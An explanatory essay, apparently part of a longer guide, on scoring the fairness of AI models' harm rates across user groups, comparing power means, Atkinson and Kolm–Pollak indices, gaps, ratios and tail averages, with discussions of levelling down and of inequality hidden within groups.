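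The corrected index, like the original, is a poor basis for a rating when used alone. If the developer of Model A halves the harm rates of groups 1 to 4 and leaves group 5 at 10%, the equivalent harm rate with p = 2 improves from 5.02% to 4.62%. But the index more than doubles, from 0.25 to 0.54, because group 5 is now further from the average. Sheriff and Maguire therefore recommend the equivalent harm rate.

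Levy and colleagues had come close to this solution. They considered and rejected the squared coefficient of variation, which is the variance divided by the square of the mean. This measure ranks lists of harm rates exactly as the corrected index does at p = 2. They rejected it partly because they mistakenly believed that it violates the transfer principle for people at high risk. When some risk moves from a person at high risk to one at lower risk, without making them swap places, the mean stays the same and the sum of the squared risks always falls.

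### Why use a power mean?

Many other curves get steeper as harm rises, so the choice of h^p needs a reason. In *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, Cyrus Cousins derives it from axioms, most of which economists already used for welfare. Cousins lists nine, but one applies only to goods and another follows from a stronger axiom on the list. For harm rates, the other seven amount to these requirements:

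- If one group's harm rate rises and no other group's rate falls, the score gets worse.
- Swapping the groups' names makes no difference.
- A tiny change in the rates never makes the score jump.
- If a group has the same harm rate under two models, the level of that rate doesn't affect which model is better.
- Multiplying every rate by the same number multiplies the score by that number.
- If every group has a rate of 1, the score is 1.
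- Bringing the rates closer to their average, without changing the average, never makes the score worse.

The first four requirements lead to a sum with a separate term for each group. The multiplication requirement restricts those terms to powers or logarithms of the rates. Adding the requirement about a rate of 1 makes the score a power mean, and the last requirement limits its exponent p to at least 1. For a good such as income, the ordinary transfer principle replaces that last requirement and limits p to at most 1. The average (p = 1) is the only power mean that meets both conditions.

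These axioms allow every finite p of 1 or more, but not the worst-off limit. In the limit, Model A's score would stay at 10% even if the harm rates of groups 1 to 4 rose to 9%, which violates the first axiom. Someone who wants to keep that axiom can still choose a very large p.

Cousins started from harm because developers train most AI models to minimize a loss, a measure of error, and there is often no neutral way to turn a loss into a benefit. Some losses, such as squared error, have no upper limit, so benefit cannot be defined as the maximum loss minus the actual loss. A harm-based score is also easier to estimate reliably from a limited sample than some welfare measures.

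Cousins's conclusion that power means are effectively the only reasonable family of measures is too strong, because it depends heavily on the requirement about multiplication. That requirement makes the score double when every harm rate doubles, which is reasonable. But it's also reasonable to want the score to rise by one percentage point when every rate does, and a power mean with a finite p above 1 doesn't do that unless all the rates are equal.

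### Counting harm or its absence

A tester could apply Atkinson's original formula, instead of the corrected one, to each group's harm-free share, which is 90% when the harm rate is 10%. A higher share is better, as with income, so the formula gives more weight to the worst-off groups. Model A's harm-free shares are 98, 98, 97, 97 and 90%, so group 5 is the "poorest".

One drawback is that the index becomes tiny. At ε = 2 it is 0.001 for Model A and 0.0001 for Model C. Maguire and Sheriff compare this to measuring inequality among billionaires whose fortunes differ by a few dollars. The differences in harm may matter a great deal, but readers of a rating would struggle to see them.

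Scoring harm-free shares instead of harm rates can also change which model wins. Model B overtakes Model A at a p of about 1.98 with harm rates, but only at an ε of about 16.6 with harm-free shares, far above the values economists normally use for incomes. The difference arises because the formula responds to ratios. A harm rate of 10% is five times as high as one of 2%, but a harm-free share of 98% is only 9% higher than one of 90%. A tester using a p of 2 and another using an ε of 2 could therefore disagree about which model is fairer, even if they examined the same responses.

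Choosing a larger ε for harm-free shares doesn't solve this. If one model has harm rates of 1% and 5% for two groups and another has 3.5% for both, then with p = 2 the unequal model scores 3.6% and the equal model is slightly better at 3.5%. If the rates are instead 10% and 50% for one model and 40% for both groups in the other, the unequal model is better, with a score of 36% against 40%. Reaching the same verdicts on harm-free shares would require an ε above about 25 at the low rates but below about 4 at the high ones, so no single ε gives both results. Cousins makes the general point that, except for the average and the worst-off limit, minimizing a harm measure on error rates isn't equivalent to maximizing a welfare measure on success rates.

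A measure has the mirror property if it gives the same ranking whether it is applied to harm rates or to harm-free shares. Health economists first asked for this property in a single inequality index. Sheriff and Maguire explain that a single index with the mirror property can't also give extra weight to the worst off, because they have the highest harm rates but the lowest harm-free shares. They therefore allow a pair of formulas, one for harm and one for its absence, and require the two equivalents to add up to 100%, so an equivalent harm rate of 6% must go with an equivalent harm-free share of 94%.

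They prove that the corrected Atkinson formula has no such partner. Any measure with the mirror property must rise by exactly one point when every harm rate rises by one point, and the power mean usually doesn't. With p = 2, adding a point to every rate raises Model A's power mean from 5.02% to 5.85% and Model B's from 5% to 6%, so Model A goes from slightly worse than Model B to better. Measurement error could easily cause such a reversal. An AI judge that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless responses in every group would add almost a point to each rate, which is enough to put Model A ahead.

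The proof assumes that the same pair of formulas has to work whatever the highest possible value is. For percentages the highest value is always 100, so a tester can get consistent rankings by adopting the convention of converting every harm-free share to a harm rate before applying the formula. This prevents the same data from producing two rankings, but it doesn't explain why harm rates are the right starting point. People who think of a model's mistakes as injuries will probably find harm rates natural, while people who think in terms of reliability may prefer harm-free shares.

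### The Kolm–Pollak equivalent

The Kolm–Pollak equivalent has the mirror property without any such convention. Its name comes from Kolm, Atkinson's forerunner, and the economist Robert Pollak. It replaces powers with exponentials:

equivalent = (1/k) · ln(w₁·e^(k·h₁) + … + wₙ·e^(k·hₙ))

The positive parameter k expresses aversion to inequality, and Sheriff and Maguire write it as −κ. When k is close to zero, the result is close to the average harm rate, and as k grows, it approaches the highest one. The extra weight on a badly served group depends here on how many percentage points higher its rate is, rather than how many times higher, as in the power mean.

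For harm-free shares, the matching formula has minus signs in front of k. Each term becomes e^(−k·(100−h)), or e^(−100k) · e^(k·h). The first factor is the same for every group, so it comes out of the logarithm as a constant, and the result is exactly 100 minus the equivalent harm rate. Model B therefore overtakes Model A at the same k under both descriptions, about 0.18 per percentage point.

This also helps explain the unusual ε of 16.6. When harm-free shares are around 95%, one percentage point is about 1.05% of the share. With ε at 16.6, each point of harm then adds about 17.5% to a group's weight, nearly the same as with a k of 0.18, so Atkinson's formula on harm-free shares is almost a Kolm–Pollak equivalent when harm is rare.

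Kolm–Pollak also addresses Cox's objection about ratios. The corrected Atkinson index is the same for two groups with harm rates of 0.1% and 0.5% as for two with rates of 10% and 50%. With Kolm–Pollak and k at 0.18, inequality raises the equivalent above the average by only 0.004 percentage points for the first pair, but by 16 points for the second. Whether this is an improvement depends on the harm. A difference between 0.1% and 0.5% hardly matters if the harm is a rude reply. But if it is fatal medical advice, many people would be alarmed that one group faces five times the risk of another, and a k of 0.18 would barely reflect that difference. Levy and colleagues saw compelling arguments for both relative and absolute comparisons of risk, and Sheriff and Maguire found little evidence about which is closer to people's actual preferences.

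The main practical disadvantage is that k has units. A k of 0.18 per percentage point becomes 18 if the tester writes harm rates as fractions (0.10 instead of 10%). A tester who switched to fractions but forgot to change k would get an equivalent of 4.01% for Model A, almost its average, and would conclude that it beats Model B. The harm exponent p has no units, so it stays the same when the tester switches to fractions.

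The units also make k hard to choose. Sheriff and Maguire calculate it from the data, by looking for the k that best matches a chosen exponent. In the notation used here,

k = (p − 1) · (h₁ + … + hₙ) / (h₁² + … + hₙ²)

For p = 2, this gives about 0.16 with Model A's harm rates and 0.37 with Model C's. Calculating k separately for each model would mean judging them by different standards, so a rating would need one fixed value for all models. Different harms may still need different values.

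Sheriff and Maguire tested the method on a U.S. rule limiting formaldehyde, which can cause cancer, in wood products. They used the Environmental Protection Agency's estimates of cancer risk for 296 million people. Before the rule, the average risk was 1.14 fatal cases per million for white people, 1.26 for Native Americans and 1.43 for Hispanic people. The corresponding Kolm–Pollak equivalents were 1.26, 1.37 and 1.58. Risk varied less among Native Americans than among white people, but not enough to offset their higher average. Plain averages would have led to much the same conclusions, and the results also held at two other levels of aversion. The example therefore shows that the method is workable, but not that it makes much difference.

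The power mean is more convenient for a rating that always starts from harm rates, because its parameter has no units and its result scales in proportion to the rates. Kolm–Pollak is safer when some people will report failure rates and others success rates. Either formula works for someone who cares only about the worst-off group, because both approach the highest harm rate as inequality aversion increases.

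### The same error in AI research

The direction problem has since reappeared in AI research. *From Efficiency to Equity*, a 2025 AI ethics conference paper by Gowaikar and colleagues, defines the Atkinson index in terms of the model's error in predicting each user's preferences, which is a harm. It gives the index's limit as 1 minus the ratio of the smallest error to the average error, so the limit reflects the best-served user. Elsewhere, the paper measures equality by the largest error of any user, citing Rawls in support, which correctly focuses on the worst-served user.

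The published formula is wrong for errors but would be right for accuracy, and Gowaikar and colleagues use both measures. The table gives the index at infinite inequality aversion for their three datasets.

| Dataset | What they measured for each user | Index | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-a-Pic (choices between AI-generated images) | Accuracy | 0.74 to 1.00 | Correct |
| AI-EDI-Space (opinions on public spaces in Montreal) | Accuracy | 0.07 to 0.08 | Correct |
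| Jester (ratings of jokes) | Squared error | 0.67 to 0.96 | Reversed |

The results for accuracy remain meaningful. In the Pick-a-Pic data, an index of 1 means the model got every test case wrong for at least one user. This happened only when the analysis included users with few test cases, for whom the model could get every case wrong by chance. Among users with more than 20 cases, the index was between 0.74 and 0.95.

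Even here, a higher index doesn't necessarily mean anyone is worse off. For one set of users with more than 20 cases, a general model called CLIP had an average accuracy of 50.7% and an index of 0.74. PickScore, a version trained on people's image preferences, had an average of 64.2% and an index of 0.79. Both pairs of figures imply an accuracy of about 13% for the worst-served user, so PickScore's index is higher because accuracy rose for other users.

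On the Jester data, Gowaikar and colleagues compared three ways of adjusting for differences in how people use a rating scale. The article gives index values of 9.6 for each of two simple methods and 6.7 for a more elaborate one called Mehestan scaling. An Atkinson index can't be greater than 1, so these are presumably tenths, as in the article's results for AI-EDI-Space. The real values would then be 0.96 for the simple methods and 0.67 for Mehestan, which makes Mehestan look much fairer.

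With the published formula, however, an index of 0.96 means that the best-served user's error is 4% of the average, and 0.67 means 33%. Mehestan gets the better score because its best-served user's error is closer to the average. The article also reports the gap between the largest and smallest errors, from which the largest error can be estimated at 2.8 to 3.0 times the average for all three methods. The corrected index in the limit is then about 1.9 and 2.0 for the simple methods and 1.8 for Mehestan, so the three score nearly the same.

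Some of the evidence for Mehestan doesn't depend on the Atkinson index. Its Gini coefficient is 0.10, against 0.14 for the other two methods, and the worst-served fifth of users have 2.8 times the error of the best-served fifth, instead of 4.8 times. Errors are therefore more evenly spread under Mehestan, but the worst-served user gains little relative to the average. Mehestan's average error is more than three times as high, at 0.89 against 0.26 and 0.27. However, the methods may put ratings on different scales, which would make those averages incomparable.

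Gowaikar and colleagues also report that as training on the jokes continued, the average error fell while the largest error for any user rose. That result doesn't depend on the direction of the Atkinson index, and it is the more worrying one for the worst-served user.

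## How the score differs from averages, gaps and ratios

Most fairness tests of AI models summarize the groups' harm rates with a simpler score than the equivalent harm rate, usually an average, a gap or a ratio. Each discards some of the information in those rates, and which model counts as fairest often depends on the score used.

The ratio in the table below is the lowest rate divided by the highest, so groups with equal rates score 1 and lower values mean more inequality. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, and it grows as the groups' rates move apart. The worst-group rate is the highest rate. The average over the worst share of cases, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, lies between the overall average and the worst-group rate. With five equally weighted groups, the worst 40% are the two groups with the highest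 rates.

| Score | Model A | Model B | Model C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm rate | 4.0% | 5.0% | 2.3% | C, A, B |
| Largest gap | 8 points | 0 | 2.5 points | B, C, A |
| Ratio of lowest to highest | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.17 | B, A, C |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0 | 1.0 point | B, C, A |
| Corrected inequality index (p = 2) | 0.25 | 0 | 0.09 | B, C, A |
| Average over the worst 40% | 6.5% | 5.0% | 3.0% | C, B, A |
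| Worst-group rate | 10.0% | 5.0% | 3.0% | C, B, A |
| Equivalent harm rate (p = 2) | 5.02% | 5.00% | 2.50% | C, B, A |

Each model comes last on at least one score. Model B has the worst average because it does a moderate amount of harm to every group, but it ranks first on every score that measures only how far apart the groups are. Model C has the worst ratio because its highest harm rate, 3%, is six times the 0.5% rate for group 1. Model A therefore ranks above Model C on the ratio, although no group does better under Model A.

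### What each score overlooks

The best-known ratio is the four-fifths rule, which U.S. employment regulators adopted in 1978. If one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate, regulators generally treat this as evidence that the hiring procedure puts the group at a disadvantage. The rule compares rates of a good outcome, so the closest counterpart for a chatbot is the harm-free share. Model A passes easily, because its lowest harm-free share (90%) is 92% of its highest (98%). With the best-served group at 98%, the model would fail only if another group's harm rate exceeded 21.6%. If a tester applied the rule to harm rates instead, Models A and C would fail by a wide margin.

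The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has a similar problem when it tests face-recognition software, which sometimes mistakes two people for one. The rate of these false matches can differ enormously between demographic groups. One of NIST's summary measures divides the highest group rate by the geometric mean of all the groups' rates, instead of by the lowest rate. This would give 3.1 for Model A, 1.0 for Model B and 1.6 for Model C, so Model C correctly scores better than Model A. But the geometric mean is still sensitive to very low rates. If a developer lowered the best-served group's rate and changed nothing else, the score would get worse, and if that rate reached zero, the score would be infinite.

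The gap and the ratio between the highest and lowest harm rates depend on only two groups, so a model with rates of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 10% scores the same as one with 2, 10, 10, 10 and 10%. The standard deviation uses every group, but it counts a group far below the average as heavily as one equally far above it. A model with a rate of 3% for four groups and 8% for the fifth has the same average (4%) and standard deviation (2 points) as a model with 5% for four groups and zero for the fifth, though most people would be more worried about the first.

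The equivalent harm rate has the same blind spot at p = 2, because at that setting it depends only on the average and the standard deviation:

equivalent harm rate = √(average² + standard deviation²)

Both models therefore score 4.5%. With p at 3, the first scores 5.0% and the second 4.6%, so a tester needs an exponent above 2 to tell them apart.

The average over the worst cases doesn't have this problem, but it leaves out all the other cases. If the harm rates for Groups 1 and 2 of Model A rose from 2% to 3%, the equivalent harm rate would rise, but the average over the worst 40% would stay the same.

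Averages and tails may also rank models the same way more often in practice than the three imaginary models suggest. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) tested 11 language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts and had three AI judges score the harm in each response. The models ranked in the same order by average score and by average over the worst 5% of prompts, except for one neighbouring pair, although the paper argues that averages hide rare but severe failures. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a slightly better average than Gemini 1.5 Pro (0.45 against 0.46) but a worse tail (3.78 against 3.50). Abhishek and colleagues note that some neighbouring models are statistically indistinguishable, so even this reversal might be chance. However, they measured the tail over prompts, not groups of users, and the worst prompts can be spread over many groups.

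### Spread and level

Of the scores in the table, the gap, the ratio, the standard deviation and every inequality index measure only spread, so they give a perfect result whenever all groups have the same rate, whether it is 1% or 50%. The average, the tail average, the worst-group rate and the equivalent harm rate depend on the level of harm.

In *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance*, Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018) worked out when the two families agree. They scored benefits rather than harms, raising each person's benefit to a power between 0 and 1 and averaging the results. This is Atkinson's welfare function without the final conversion back into units of benefit. They proved that if two outcomes have the same average benefit, this score and the Atkinson index always rank them identically, with ε equal to 1 minus the power. The corresponding result for harm follows from the formulas,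 because the equivalent harm rate is the average multiplied by (1 + the corrected index), so if the averages are equal, only the index can affect the ranking.

When the averages differ, inequality measures and welfare scores can rank models in opposite orders. In an example by Heidari and colleagues, one model gives five people a benefit of 0.8 each, and another gives them 0.78, 0.90, 0.92, 1.10 and 1.30. Under the second model, four people gain at least 0.10 and the fifth loses only 0.02. Any measure of pure inequality still ranks the first model higher, while the welfare score ranks the second higher.

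Heidari and colleagues also compared five classifiers on COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants used to predict who will reoffend. In their scoring, a defendant received a benefit of 0 when the classifier wrongly predicted a new crime, 1 when it was right and 1.5 when it wrongly predicted no crime. The Atkinson index and the welfare score ranked the classifiers identically. This is roughly what the theorem implies, because the average benefits were all between 0.89 and 0.97. Using a spread score instead of a welfare score therefore makes little difference to the ranking when the candidates are about equally good overall. Chatbots can differ much more, as with Model B, whose average harm rate is more than twice Model C's but which still rates as fairer on every spread score.

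### Levelling down

Model B is worse than Model A for four of the five groups, yet it scores as perfectly fair on a gap metric. Only group 5 benefits, with its harm rate falling from 10% to 5%. Choosing Model B would be defensible if there were no way to help group 5 without hurting the others, but the gap is the same whether or not hurting them was necessary. The table adds two more imaginary models, one that helps group 5 without hurting the others and one that makes everyone as badly off as group 5.

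| Harm rates (%) | Gap (points) | Corrected index (p = 2) | Worst-group rate | Equivalent harm rate (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 10 (Model A) | 8 | 0.25 | 10% | 5.02% |
| 2, 2, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 0.06 | 5% | 3.19% |
| 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 (Model B) | 0 | 0 | 5% | 5.00% |
| 10, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 10.00% |

The last row is pure levelling down, because four groups lose and nobody gains. It still gets a perfect score on the gap, and the corrected inequality index has the same fault, as any index of spread must. The worst-group rate neither rewards nor penalizes levelling down, since it is 10% in both the first and last rows. It also can't distinguish the second row from the third. Of the four scores, only the equivalent harm rate gets worse from Model A to the last row, and it ranks the second row clearly first.

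Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that much of fairness research has this fault. They imagine an AI system that predicts lung cancer and misses more future cases among Black patients than among white ones. The developer can set the system to flag more borderline Black patients as high risk, which catches more cancers but also leads to some unnecessary scans. Eventually, flagging more patients would cause too many false alarms, but the system is still better at detecting cancer in white patients. The developer can then close the gap only by relabelling some white patients as low risk. Some of them will have cancers that nobody finds in time, and no Black patient will be better off.

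Few developers would do this deliberately, but it can result from how they choose a model. They typically look for the most accurate model among those that treat the groups nearly equally. Equalizing the groups with the least loss of accuracy means changing the least certain predictions, and every group has some of those. Usually, the disadvantaged group improves enough to close part of the gap, and the advantaged group gets worse, which closes the rest.

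Mittelstadt and colleagues found this pattern when they ran standard examples from two popular fairness toolkits, Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360. The disadvantaged groups did improve, so the examples don't prove that anyone suffered needlessly, as Mittelstadt and colleagues concede. They have better evidence from an earlier computer vision study by Zietlow and colleagues, in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall, the share of real cases that a model detects, but lowered average recall for every group. Someone who looked only at the gap would have counted this as an improvement.

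Mittelstadt and colleagues object to reporting a single measure of disparity, because a smaller gap may mean that the worst-off group gained, that the others lost, or both, and the number alone doesn't show which. They consider gaps a useful warning that a system treats groups differently, but they oppose using them to choose a model.

### Equality for its own sake

Strict egalitarians hold that inequality is bad in itself, even when it has no bad effects. They therefore accept that levelling down improves an outcome in one respect. If everyone's harm rate rises to 10%, the outcome is better in that respect because nobody is worse off than anyone else any more.

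Opponents reply that an outcome can't be better in any respect if it is better for nobody. Mittelstadt and colleagues cite the extreme case of a lifeboat that will sink with all three passengers unless one goes overboard. If only equality mattered, all three should drown. Hardly anyone accepts that conclusion. Most egalitarians are pluralists who value welfare as well as equality, so they can say that levelling down is better in one way but worse overall.

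A few AI researchers have nevertheless defended strictly equal error rates. Kuppler and colleagues, whom Mittelstadt and colleagues quote, see no obvious reason why some people should deserve or need a higher chance of a wrong prediction than others. That seems right, but it is a reason to lower the higher error rate and doesn't show that anyone benefits when a developer raises the lower one.

The legal argument is stronger, at least in the United States. In *Heckler v. Mathews* (1984), men sought Social Security benefits that were available to wives and widows but not to husbands and widowers. As Mittelstadt and colleagues describe the case, the Supreme Court treated the injury as the stigma of unequal treatment, not the missing money, so the government could remedy it by denying the benefit to women too. Such reasoning might support a company that equalizes harm rates by raising some of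 them.

But another of their cases shows why legality doesn't settle the moral question. When a court ordered Jackson, Mississippi, to desegregate its public swimming pools, the city closed them, and in *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971) the Supreme Court upheld the closure. Black and white residents now had equal access because the city ran no pools, but Black residents had gained nowhere to swim, and the city had shown that it would rather close its pools than integrate them.

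Levelling down can be reasonable. Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the courts considered whether same-sex couples could marry, and local gay and lesbian people saw this as support for their cause. It can also be reasonable when groups compete for something scarce. If a college can't afford to fund women's sports at the level of its most lavish men's teams, it may have to spend less on the men's teams.

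Safe answers from a chatbot are rarely scarce in this sense. A good answer to an English speaker doesn't leave one fewer for a Swahili speaker, although a developer's budget for improving the model is limited. The case for levelling down therefore looks weak for most of the harms a fairness rating would cover. Someone who still thinks equality matters in itself can publish the gap next to the equivalent harm rate. That rate also takes inequality into account, but it never gives a better score to a model that is worse for some groups and better for none, which a strict egalitarian will regard as a defect.

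### Indices that need no groups

All of these scores require the tester to know who belongs to which group. Technology companies often lack this information, or don't want to guess their users' race or religion. Some have computed inequality indices over individual users instead.

*Fairness through Experimentation* describes how LinkedIn applied the Atkinson index to thousands of A/B tests over more than a year, mostly to measure inequality in engagement, which the company treats as a benefit. Changes that had no effect on the average user often helped some users and hurt others, usually unintentionally. Faster pages and an app for slow connections reduced inequality because they mainly helped the least active members. Instant notifications about new jobs also reduced it, by raising engagement more among people with weak professional networks than among people with strong ones. Discrimination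 law doesn't protect people based on network strength, so a standard comparison of protected groups could easily have missed this effect.

LinkedIn's results also include a mild case of levelling down. The index improved when the company bundled notifications for its most active members, so that someone whose post attracted 55 reactions no longer received 55 alerts. This reduced inequality at the top but did nothing for the least active members. The most active members may well have been grateful for fewer alerts, but the index would have improved whether or not they liked the change.

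Twitter compared several indices before choosing how to monitor its timeline. Lazovich, Belli and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Disparate Outcomes of Content Recommendation Algorithms with Distributional Inequality Metrics*, analysed how much attention, again a good rather than a harm, more than 100 million authors received for their tweets in August 2021. Attention was most unequal for the actions that share a tweet with a reader's own followers. The algorithm's suggestions of tweets from outside a reader's network were also more skewed for authors with few followers.

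Lazovich and colleagues judged the candidate indices by criteria such as stability across samples, ease of explanation and whether an analyst can adjust which part of the distribution matters most. The Atkinson index can be adjusted this way, unlike the standard Gini coefficient. The forum post *utilitarian inequality metrics* also argues for the Atkinson index, on the grounds that the Gini rests on bad assumptions about which inequalities are worst.

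The Twitter data show a practical weakness in Atkinson's formula. Many authors receive no shares or replies, and these zeros make the index equal 1 whenever ε is 1 or more, so the worst-off limit is useless. Lazovich and colleagues state that the index always approaches 1 as ε grows, but this is true only when someone has nothing.

An index over individuals is an imperfect substitute for a comparison of groups. Inequality could be high while every demographic group has the same average, or low while one small group has nearly all of the disadvantage. *Reducing Population-level Inequality Can Improve Demographic Group Fairness* (Ghosh, Lazovich and colleagues, 2024), a study of Twitter data, recommends inequality indices as a stand-in for the average disparity between demographic groups when nobody can measure it directly, but not for finding the largest disparity, which someone concerned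 about the worst-off group most needs to know.

In *Fairboard*, Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open-source AI models that outline brain tumours on scans from 648 patients. They ranked the models once by performance and once by a combination of seven inequality indices computed across patients, including the Atkinson and the Gini. The two rankings broadly agreed. One model came first in both, and newer models tended to be more accurate and more consistent across patients. Part of the agreement may be arithmetic, because several of the accuracy measures have a maximum, and patients' scores can't differ much when nearly all of them are close to it.

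*Fairboard* uses some measures that are better when higher, such as the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's, along with distances between the two outlines, which are better when lower. The Atkinson index responds mainly to low values, so it depends mostly on the worst-served patients for overlap and the best-served ones for distance, unless the analyst first converts one kind of measure into the other. This makes the agreement between the rankings easier to interpret for overlap than for distance.

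The choice between measuring a good and measuring a harm can also arise when the measure doesn't count errors. In *Measuring Epistemic Unfairness for Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Quaresmini, Piccinin and Breschi (2026) want to measure whether online platforms give people the credibility they deserve. They define the harm as the shortfall between a person's ideal credibility and the credibility the platform gives them, and they propose applying inequality indices to goods such as credibility itself. An index of credibility and an index of shortfalls can rank two platforms differently, for the same reason that harm-free shares and harm rates can rank Models A and B differently.

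### Inequality inside groups

A group's harm rate is itself an average, so it can hide differences within the group. Suppose that in every group under Model B, half the users write formally and have a harm rate of 1%, while the other half write informally and have a rate of 9%. All five groups still average 5%, so the gap between groups is zero and the equivalent harm rate is 5%. If the tester splits each group by writing style, the equivalent harm rate with p at 2 rises to 6.4%. Model A would still score 5.02% if everyone within each of its groups had the same rate, which would make it clearly better than Model B.

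Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, developed a way to measure how much inequality group averages hide. They used generalized entropy, a family of indices related to Atkinson's. For benefits b₁ to bₙ with average μ, the version in their experiments is

index = [ (b₁/μ)² + … + (bₙ/μ)² − n ] / 2n

Applied to harm rates, this formula would rank models in the same order as the corrected inequality index at p = 2. Speicher and colleagues apply it to benefits instead, scoring an undeserved favourable prediction as 2, a correct prediction as 1 and an undeserved unfavourable prediction as 0.

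Generalized entropy is the exact sum of a between-group part and a within-group part. The between-group part is the index computed after replacing each person's benefit with their group's average. The within-group part is a weighted sum of the inequality inside each group. In a ten-person example by Speicher and colleagues, total inequality is 0.2. The three groups have average benefits of 1, 0.75 and 1.25, which gives a between-group part of 0.025, so seven-eighths of the inequality is inside the groups.

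In real data, the between-group part was a smaller share of total inequality. Speicher and colleagues used COMPAS data on 5,786 defendants and census data on the incomes of 44,434 people, which they grouped by race and gender. For one classifier on COMPAS, total inequality reached about 0.6 as they varied the cut-off for a favourable prediction, but the between-group part never exceeded about 0.01.

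Differences between groups can still matter. Each person received a single prediction, worth 0, 1 or 2, so even a classifier that made errors purely at random would produce much inequality between individuals. The same would happen if a tester scored a chatbot on one response per user. To separate bad luck from consistently bad service, the tester needs several responses for each user or type of user.

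*Fairboard* has data closer to this, because all 18 models processed the same patients. Ruffle and colleagues found that the patient's identity accounted for 31% to 72% of the variation in performance, depending on the measure, while the choice of model accounted for only 4% to 22%. Some patients' tumours were hard for nearly every model. Six recorded factors, including age, sex, diagnosis and tumour grade, explained only 2% to 28% of the variation. A hospital that compared patients by these factors alone would miss much of the difference between well-served and badly served patients.

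Exposure on social media is similarly unequal within groups. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) measured how X, formerly Twitter, distributed exposure among accounts that its users didn't follow. The average Gini coefficient within groups of left-leaning, right-leaning and balanced users was above 0.45, and was highest for right-leaning users. Even if the groups had been treated the same on average, a few accounts in each would have had far more exposure than the rest.

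Narrowing the gap between groups can increase inequality within them. Speicher and colleagues used an existing fairness method on COMPAS to reduce the difference in errors between white and non-white defendants. As the difference shrank, inequality among white defendants rose almost steadily, and at some settings total inequality rose as well. They also proved that if the classifier with the least total inequality isn't also the one with the least between-group inequality, then minimizing between-group inequality alone must increase both within-group and total inequality.

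Dividing people into finer groups reveals more of this hidden inequality. When Speicher and colleagues divided the COMPAS defendants by race, gender and age together instead of by one characteristic, the between-group part became a larger share of the total. A tester could in principle continue until every user was a separate group and no inequality was hidden, but the rates of very small groups would be mostly noise.

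## Choosing the aversion parameter and the group weights

Before calculating an equivalent harm rate, a tester has to choose the harm exponent p and a weight for each group. The tester can't determine either from the test results, and both can change which model ranks first. A value such as p = 2 means little to most readers, so it helps to express it as a trade-off between groups.

### What a value of p means

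Suppose the developer of Model A can reduce harm either in group 1, which has a harm rate of 2%, or in group 5, which has a rate of 10%. The formula raises each rate h to the power p, and a small change in h changes h^p in proportion to h^(p−1). With equal weights, preventing one point of harm in group 5 therefore counts

(10/2)^(p−1)

times as much as preventing one point in group 1. The last column of the table shows how much of the improvement in Model A's score would come from group 5 if all five rates fell by the same small amount.

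| Harm exponent (p) | Value of a point in group 5 relative to group 1 | Group 5's share of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20% |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 33% |
| 2 | 5 | 50% |
| 3 | 25 | 79% |
| 5 | 625 | 98% |

These figures are exact only for small changes, and one percentage point is a large change for a group whose rate is 2%. At p = 2, lowering group 5's rate from 10% to 9% actually improves the score about 6 times as much as lowering group 1's from 2% to 1%.

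The calculation can also start from a chosen weighting and find p. Someone who thinks a point in group 5 should count three times as much as one in group 1 needs a p of 1 + ln 3 / ln 5, or about 1.68. That p also determines the relative weights of all the other groups. For example, a point in group 5 would count 2.3 times as much as one in a group at 3%, and if that seems wrong, the person may want to adjust p.

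Raising p can reduce the weight on a badly served group if another group is worse off. If a model's harm rates are 2, 2, 3, 8 and 10%, the 8% group's share of the weight rises from 20% at p = 1 to 35% at p = 3, but falls to 12% at p = 10 because most of the weight moves to the 10% group. Yeo describes the same pattern for incomes, where groups between the richest and the poorest can gain weight and then lose it as ε rises.

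### Where two models change places

To find the switching point of about 1.98, above which Model B overtakes Model A, a tester sets the two equivalent harm rates equal. Because Model B has a rate of 5% for every group, the equation simplifies to

2 · 0.4^p + 2 · 0.6^p + 2^p = 5

where each number raised to the power p is one of Model A's rates divided by 5%. The left side is 4.26 at p = 1.5 and 5.04 at p = 2, so the answer lies between them. Repeatedly halving the interval soon gives 1.98.

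At that value, a point of harm in group 5 counts 4.8 times as much as one in group 1. Readers can therefore choose between the models without an opinion about p, by deciding whether harm in group 5 deserves more or less than about five times the weight of harm in group 1. A tester who published only the scores at p = 2 would report that Model B wins by 0.02 points, and few readers would realize that a slightly lower p reverses the result.

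Some pairs of models have no switching point. Model C beats the other two at every p, so in this example people with different views about inequality disagree only about which model ranks second.

Yeo gives an example in which two groups of equal size earn $70,000 and $100,000. One policy gives each person in the poorer group $5,000, and the other gives each person in the richer group $20,000. The second policy costs four times as much and raises average income more, but the first has the higher equivalent income when ε is above about 3.37.

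The ranking of two models can also reverse more than once as p rises. If one model has harm rates of 3, 3, 3, 3 and 10% and another has 1, 1, 1, 9 and 9%, the second is better at p = 1 because its average is lower. The first is better from about 1.2 to 6.6 because only one of its groups has a high rate. Above 6.6 the second is better again because its highest rate is 9% instead of 10%. A tester should therefore compare the scores over a wide range of p before searching for an exact crossing point.

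### Values from official practice

The switching point shows where the verdict changes, but some readers will also want to know what value of p is normal. Research on income is the obvious source. In Atkinson's formula, an extra dollar for someone with a fifth of another person's income counts 5^ε times as much. For harm, a small reduction for a group with five times another's harm rate counts 5^(p−1) times as much, so setting p to 1 + ε makes the two multiples equal.

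According to Sheriff and Maguire, the U.S. Census Bureau often reports the Atkinson index with ε at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. These values correspond to a p of 1.25, 1.5 and 1.75, all of which put Model A ahead of Model B. The United Nations uses an ε of 1 in its inequality-adjusted Human Development Index, which corresponds to a p of 2 and puts Model B ahead.

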